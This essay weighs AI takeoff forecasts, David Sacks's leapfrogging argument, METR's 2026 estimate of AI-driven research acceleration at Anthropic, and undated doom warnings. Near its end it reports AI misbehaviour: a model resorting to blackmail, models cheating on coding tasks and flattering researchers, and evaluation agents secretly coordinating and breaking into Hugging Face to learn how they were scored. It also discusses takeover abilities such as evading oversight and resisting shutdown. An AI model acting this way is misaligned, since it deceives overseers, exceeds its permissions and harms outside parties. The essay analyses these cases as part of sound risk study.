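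A gradual takeoff can still be very fast. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

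| Forecast | Who pulls ahead | What it depends on | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2021 | Whoever has the first AI that can keep improving itself | A threshold, perhaps with little warning | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | One project if takeoff is fast, perhaps nobody if it is slow | The length of takeoff and the gap between projects | None |
| Christiano, 2018 and 2021 | Probably nobody by much | Heavy investment by many companies | None |
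| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | One American company, with China close behind | AI speeding up AI research | A lead of 3–9 months in late 2025, and a runaway in 2027 |

### The leader's margin in *AI 2027*

Only the last row gives a number for 2025. In the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues put the other AI companies 3 to 9 months behind their fictional leader, OpenBrain, in late 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it put the real lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. The forecast missed, since the two ranges don't overlap. One reader of the grading thought even 0 to 2 months was too generous to the forecast, because the companies had concentrated on different things and each was ahead in something. Sacks had made the same observation about specialisation in August 2025.

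The scenario still has more overtaking than his post suggests. In early 2026, several rivals release models that match or beat OpenBrain's Agent-0, and one of them is openly available. OpenBrain responds with Agent-1. Late that year the others again seem to be catching up, until OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much.

In early 2026, AI starts helping OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would, but the effect on its lead is small at first. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more computing power for the other half, so overall progress becomes about 25% faster. Over a year, that would gain OpenBrain three months on a rival that got no help from AI. In January 2027, a new model, Agent-2, triples the speed of algorithmic work. Overall progress then runs at twice its normal speed, so OpenBrain gains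 a month on such a rival every month, and the gains grow from there.

Even then, China's leading company stays close. It is about six months behind in mid-2026, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Scott Alexander wrote in his summary on Astral Codex Ten that China "maintains near-parity" after the theft. This part of the forecast has been more accurate than the part about American rivals. China's companies mostly publish their models, and in mid-2026 the best openly available models were only months behind the best closed ones. That comparison covers only released models, though, while the scenario's six-month gap is measured from OpenBrain's best model.

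### What leapfrogging can refute

Sacks's argument, as Marginal Revolution reprinted it, comes to this:

- The doomers predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model leaves the others behind.
- During such a takeoff, rivals could not keep overtaking the leader.
- In August 2025, rivals kept overtaking the leader.
- So no such takeoff was under way in August 2025.
- So the doomers were wrong.

The argument supports the claim that no takeoff was under way. To show that the doomers were wrong, it also needs the premise that they had said takeoff would be under way by then. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had said so, and *AI 2027* had put it about seventeen months later. The fact that companies were close together before takeoff doesn't disprove a prediction that one would pull ahead during it.

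The claim that rivals could not keep overtaking each other also holds only for a takeoff inside one company. Christiano described a different kind, in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field's research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. Companies could keep overtaking each other throughout such a takeoff. But by his own test, his slow takeoff hadn't started in 2025 either, since world output was nowhere near doubling in four years. The close race fits Christiano's theory better than Yudkowsky's but doesn't yet confirm it.

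Sacks ended with a milder claim, that AI's capabilities were "more decentralized than many predicted". That was true, at least compared with what *AI 2027* predicted. If he had made only that claim and cited the scenario's lead of 3 to 9 months, he would have had a real forecast to criticize, though it was for the end of the year.

### Whether a close race makes a runaway less likely

Critics can make a better argument by conceding that the close race of 2025 didn't refute anybody and claiming only that it made a later runaway lead less likely. Balaji Srinivasan's forecast of a balance of power, which Sacks quoted, rests on this reasoning.

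The close race in 2025 is surely some evidence against one company eventually pulling far ahead. Suppose someone had put the chance of that at 50%. They expected a close race in 2025 with 90% probability if no company would ever pull far ahead, and with 60% probability if one would. After seeing the close race, they should lower their estimate from 50% to 40%. Christiano's point about investment explains why the 90% figure might be higher than the 60% figure. If good ideas spread quickly and every company is already spending heavily, few cheap improvements are left for one company to find alone.

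How far the estimate should fall depends on the kind of takeoff one expects. A follower of Yudkowsky would barely lower it, because he thinks companies can be level until one crosses the threshold. If takeoff then lasts a few days, a two-week lead is enough to win. A close race makes it harder to predict which company will win, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any company will.

Even in a slower takeoff, a small lead can come to matter much more without getting any longer. If two companies follow exactly the same path two months apart, the leader is at first ahead by two months of ordinary progress. Once AI makes research ten times as fast, the same lead equals 20 months of ordinary progress, about the time between the release of GPT-4 and OpenAI's announcement of o3. The follower still gets there two months later, but in the meantime the leader has a far better model. That might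 not be enough to dominate anyone, and the follower might catch up sooner by stealing the model or hiring the people who built it.

Christiano's rule that heavy investment shrinks leads has at least one large exception. In 2021 he noted that Nvidia was selling its chips for about ten times their cost because it was so far ahead. He expected competitors to reduce that lead, and Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. Hundreds of billions of dollars in investment evidently don't guarantee close competition, though a chipmaker's lead may last longer than a lead in AI models, since nobody can copy a chip business by hiring a few researchers.

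Some doomers would also disagree with Sacks that the lack of a single leader is reassuring, because a single leader was never their only fear. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Raemon called Christiano's gradual world "potentially more frightening" than Yudkowsky's, because surprising events along the way could upset any plan.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2025 nobody could point to a company whose AI was clearly speeding up its own research, but by November 2026 METR could. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised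 if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies on an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The tests are also getting too easy for the best models, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

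METR's staff guessed that AI's help with research was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. *AI 2027* had AI making algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which works out at only about 1.45 times for progress as a whole. The two measures aren't the same, but the comparison helps explain why Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put reality several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI.)

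This is still some way from the self-improving model in Sacks's post. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to progress accelerating further over the next year.

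Outsiders must take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. But METR took no payment, and its staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

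Sacks was very probably right that no takeoff was under way when he wrote his post. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but that was eleven months after the post. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025.

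But his method would have been slow to detect one. He compared models companies had released, and Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models Anthropic was using internally. That makes Garrison Lovely's worry about hidden leads more concrete.

METR's report can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead, because METR studied only one company. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The lower figure includes Anthropic's models, so it isn't an estimate for Anthropic's rivals alone. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

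Faster revenue growth could let one company pull ahead even without better technology, because revenue pays for computing power. In early 2026, Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's every year, though Todd doubted that such growth would necessarily last. By September, Anthropic was the largest AI company by revenue.

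Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have public models at or near the frontier in December 2026, which is surprising if only Anthropic has sped up. A company that progressed twice as fast as before for a year would gain a full year on rivals that kept their old pace. Either METR's estimate is too high, or Anthropic is holding back much better models than it sells, or its rivals have sped up too. Mowshowitz says that METR's findings match what OpenAI has been reporting about itself, which makes the last explanation the most likely. If so, AI has begun to speed up its own development while the companies keep overtaking each other, a combination that Sacks thought impossible and that Christiano had described in 2021.

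## Warnings that set no date

Most of the best-known warnings about AI describe what would happen if someone built a certain kind of system, but give no date for building it. A disappointing product launch in 2025 couldn't refute a warning like that. But a few statements from 2023 were about GPT-5 or the next rounds of training, so critics had a better chance of finding a failed prediction among them.

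### The letter, the statement and the book

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, called for all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter presented the worst dangers as questions, such as whether to develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It gave no date for that beyond the word "eventually".

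Two months later, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, published in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), gives no date or probability, and the press release is about "advanced, future AI systems". One could argue that the risk is too small to deserve such priority, but GPT-5's launch has little bearing on that.

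Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that if somebody builds "a too-powerful AI, under present conditions", he expects everyone to die shortly afterwards. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares published in September 2025, makes the same argument at book length. The warning applies only if the AI is much smarter than people and its makers used something like today's methods.

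On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they can't make "hard calls", such as when dangerous AI will arrive. "Maybe it'll take another ten years," they write. "Or maybe a breakthrough will come tomorrow." They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have known that the first bomb would be ready in six years. The comparison is fair about dates, but Szilard had already detected the neutrons that uranium atoms release when they split, so he had laboratory evidence for the key step in a chain reaction. Critics say that the book has no comparable evidence.

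Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that between 2021 and 2023, Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI from 2049 to 2033, which they take as a sign that AI keeps surprising experts by its speed. In 2025, though, the site's date for AGI moved three years further into the future, so the surprises have not all been in one direction.

In spring 2023, Paul Christiano said on a podcast that there was maybe "up to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after" AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) introduced this as a warning of a possible calamity "in the near future". But in the words it quoted, Christiano was describing how soon doom might follow human-level AI, not when human-level AI would arrive. Readers of such articles could easily have come to think that safety advocates had predicted an early catastrophe.

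*Managing AI Risks*, a paper from October 2023, did give a window. It asked people to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas "within the current decade or the next", or by about 2040.

### What people said about GPT-5 before it existed

Yudkowsky's essay in TIME mentions GPT-5 in an aside about consciousness. He wrote that if GPT-5 was as big a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3, people could no longer justifiably call it "probably not self-aware" and would have to admit that they didn't know. GPT-5 was nearly that big a step by METR's time horizon, but not by the computing power used for pretraining. Even if it met the condition, its launch could not confirm or refute the remark, because there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

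The same essay comes closer to giving a date. Yudkowsky wrote of the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth while "thinking she's not going to get a chance to grow up". Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so she would reach adulthood about a dozen years later, in roughly 2035. He gave no probability, and he also wrote that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when", but a reader could still reasonably conclude that he expected a catastrophe before then.

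Some campaigners said that the next model would probably be safe. PauseAI, which wanted a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, said that GPT-4 would not kill everyone and that "most next AI models" probably wouldn't be an existential threat either. It thought the danger would come eventually if companies kept building more powerful models. GPT-5 was not an existential threat, which is consistent with what PauseAI had said.

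Critics can fairly cite GPT-5 against the pause letter's choice of threshold. The labs did not pause, and by August 2025 they had trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, none of which had caused a catastrophe. Each safe release is some evidence that stopping at GPT-4 would have been too early, though it doesn't prove the precaution was foolish, since people often take serious risks without coming to harm. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which has over 134,000 signatures, instead calls for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

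The statement most open to the critics' attack came from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute and had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. In spring 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he put the chance of a "life ending disaster" at 1% to 50% for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train AI. He took 7% as a middle figure and said these increases were happening every 6 to 18 months. After five or six more, he said, "we are more likely dead than not".

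Tallinn named no year, but his warning implies a timetable. Five increases at six-month intervals would have ended in autumn 2025, and six at 18-month intervals would end in spring 2032. His arithmetic is wrong. The table shows the chance that humanity survives a given number of increases at his lowest, middle and highest figures.

| Tenfold increases | Survival at 1% risk each | At 7% each | At 50% each |
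|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% | 13% |
| 6 | 94% | 65% | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 48% | 0.1% |

At a 7% risk per increase, people would still have about a two-in-three chance of being alive after six increases, and death would become the more likely outcome only after ten. For his conclusion to hold after six, each increase would have to carry a risk of about 11%.

Computing power also grew more slowly than Tallinn expected. At the threefold yearly growth that Aschenbrenner estimated, a tenfold increase takes about two years, so there was roughly one such increase between the interview and GPT-5's release. Tallinn's middle figure gives a 93% chance of surviving one increase, so surviving it is hardly evidence against that figure, but it is evidence against his upper one. Someone who initially considered a 1% risk and a 50% risk per increase equally likely should favour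 1% by two to one after one safe increase, and by nearly eight to one after three.

Tallinn also warned about a future model, GPT-6. People had recently experimented with ChaosGPT, an agent whose maker had told it to destroy humanity, and Tallinn said that with GPT-6 inside it "you might not be safe at all anymore". OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models and humanity has survived, but Tallinn said only "might", and he was talking about a model that somebody had deliberately given a murderous goal.

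Tallinn's interview contained an alarming statement about the next few models that critics could have cited, but neither Sacks nor Krishnan did. Even Tallinn put the world's chance of surviving the next model above 50%, and his middle estimate implied that survival was very likely.

### El Louadi's charge

In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi accuses *AI 2027* and the book of asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. Neither makes that full claim, because the near certainty comes from the book, which sets no deadline, and the rough deadline comes from *AI 2027*, which does not claim near certainty.

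*AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving well within a decade, but it has two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down and makes its AI safe, and people survive. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, also thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that even a superhuman coder would not arrive until after 2050, so he can't have thought that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy anyone by 2035. El Louadi's word "obsolete" is better supported, because AI takes over most human work in both endings.

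Sympathetic readers also found the scenario frightening. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, took it to predict "a strong chance" that everyone would effectively be dead in six years, and said that this matched his own best guess. Even that alarming reading is weaker than "almost certainly". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), an earlier paper about the same two texts, was more careful, saying that according to the scenario the danger could come "possibly as early as 2027".

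El Louadi is right that the book is confident. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book as claiming that life on Earth will end if the AI companies succeed. This summary leaves open whether they will succeed and when.

In his comparison table, El Louadi describes the book's thesis as "any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity", with no date, and says that *AI 2027* considers superhuman AI "likely by 2027". Both descriptions are closer to the texts than his abstract is.

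He could have found better support outside the book. Taylor's list quotes Yudkowsky's 2025 reply to the idea that humanity had five years left: "Wow, that's a lot of time." Yudkowsky said he was partly joking, but the remark suggests he privately expects superintelligence sooner than the book commits him to. Critics can hold him to that expectation if they cite the remark and not the book.

### What a slow year can change

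El Louadi also argues that people should become more sceptical of an imminent catastrophe because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since I. J. Good described one. This is a reasonable argument about timing, but Good's claim was about what an "ultraintelligent" machine would do, and nobody has built one. The absence of an explosion shows that such machines are hard to build, but not what they would do.

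A single slow year can lower the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2033, say, but it doesn't lower Christiano's estimate of a 50-50 chance of doom afterwards, because that estimate doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

Slow progress could eventually reduce that second figure too, by giving researchers more time. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. If AI stalled for thirty years and researchers used the time well, companies would no longer be building it "under present conditions", and his warning would no longer apply, though it would not have been wrong. A real slowdown would therefore be excellent news on his own account, but one disappointing year would provide only a small part of the time he thinks may be needed.

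Christiano's September 2026 warning about superintelligence was conditional in the same way. Axios reports that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, said "most people could die" if humans lost control of it. Better alignment would prevent that loss of control, however fast AI advanced.

None of this shows that the warnings are right. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The speed of progress in 2025 hardly bears on the first two. Critics who want to refute the book need evidence about how AI systems behave, and some have offered it.

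### Whether such a warning can fail

Unlike a forecast for 2027, a warning that says only what superintelligence would do can't be shown wrong until superintelligence exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, so they have an interest in the answer. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book has none. They don't demand a murderous superintelligence as evidence.

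The book's claim would be proven false if someone built superintelligence with today's methods and people were still alive years later. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive to record the result, and either way it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky thinks that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. He compares people facing a hostile superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing the moves. But we are sure about Stockfish because chess programs have beaten people in many games. Nobody has yet faced a superintelligence, so confidence that it would win has to come from theory or from the behaviour of weaker AI.

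Writers on AI risk disagree about how much we can learn from weaker AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a sharp line between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that could, and that safety methods tested on the weaker kind must work the first time they are used on the stronger. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not others. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. If they are right, the warnings will be tested many times before AI could kill everyone, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's view most of the evidence will come from systems too weak to settle the matter. The charge that the warnings can't be tested is therefore strongest against people who expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and much weaker against those, like Christiano, who expect gradual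 progress.

Safety advocates have made some predictions about weaker systems. In 2023 Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that "we absolutely are" going to build AI agents with bad goals, rejecting the reassurance, which he attributed to Yann LeCun and others, that nobody would be stupid enough to do so. He also argued that developers who select AI by its behaviour, without understanding its inner workings, may end up with AI whose motives they didn't choose. *AI 2027* was more specific, predicting that by late 2025 the leading company's model would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in contrived tests, would sometimes hide its failures to get better ratings. The flattery was easy to predict, since researchers had already documented it in 2023.

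Several results from 2025 fit these predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares list, among others, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. They say such cases are just what one would expect if training gives AI "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. That is a good objection to the word "alien", because an AI that had learned bad habits from human writing might do the same things. It is less reassuring about control, because the developers didn't want a model that blackmails or cheats, wherever it learned to do so.

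The critics have evidence too. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its developers never trained it for, and Barnett and colleagues say that people rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They add that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them and fixed the problems it noticed. They think the book's theory would "most naturally predict" the opposite. But if it does, the theory is testable after all, and their objection should be that the evidence so far counts against it.

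The 2026 International AI Safety Report gave both sides more to cite. It found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. People can test for all of these abilities, so a warning without a date can still come with signs to watch for.

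That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, from August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is very different from wanting to kill people, but the agents had evaded oversight and broken into a real company's systems, which are two of the abilities on the list.
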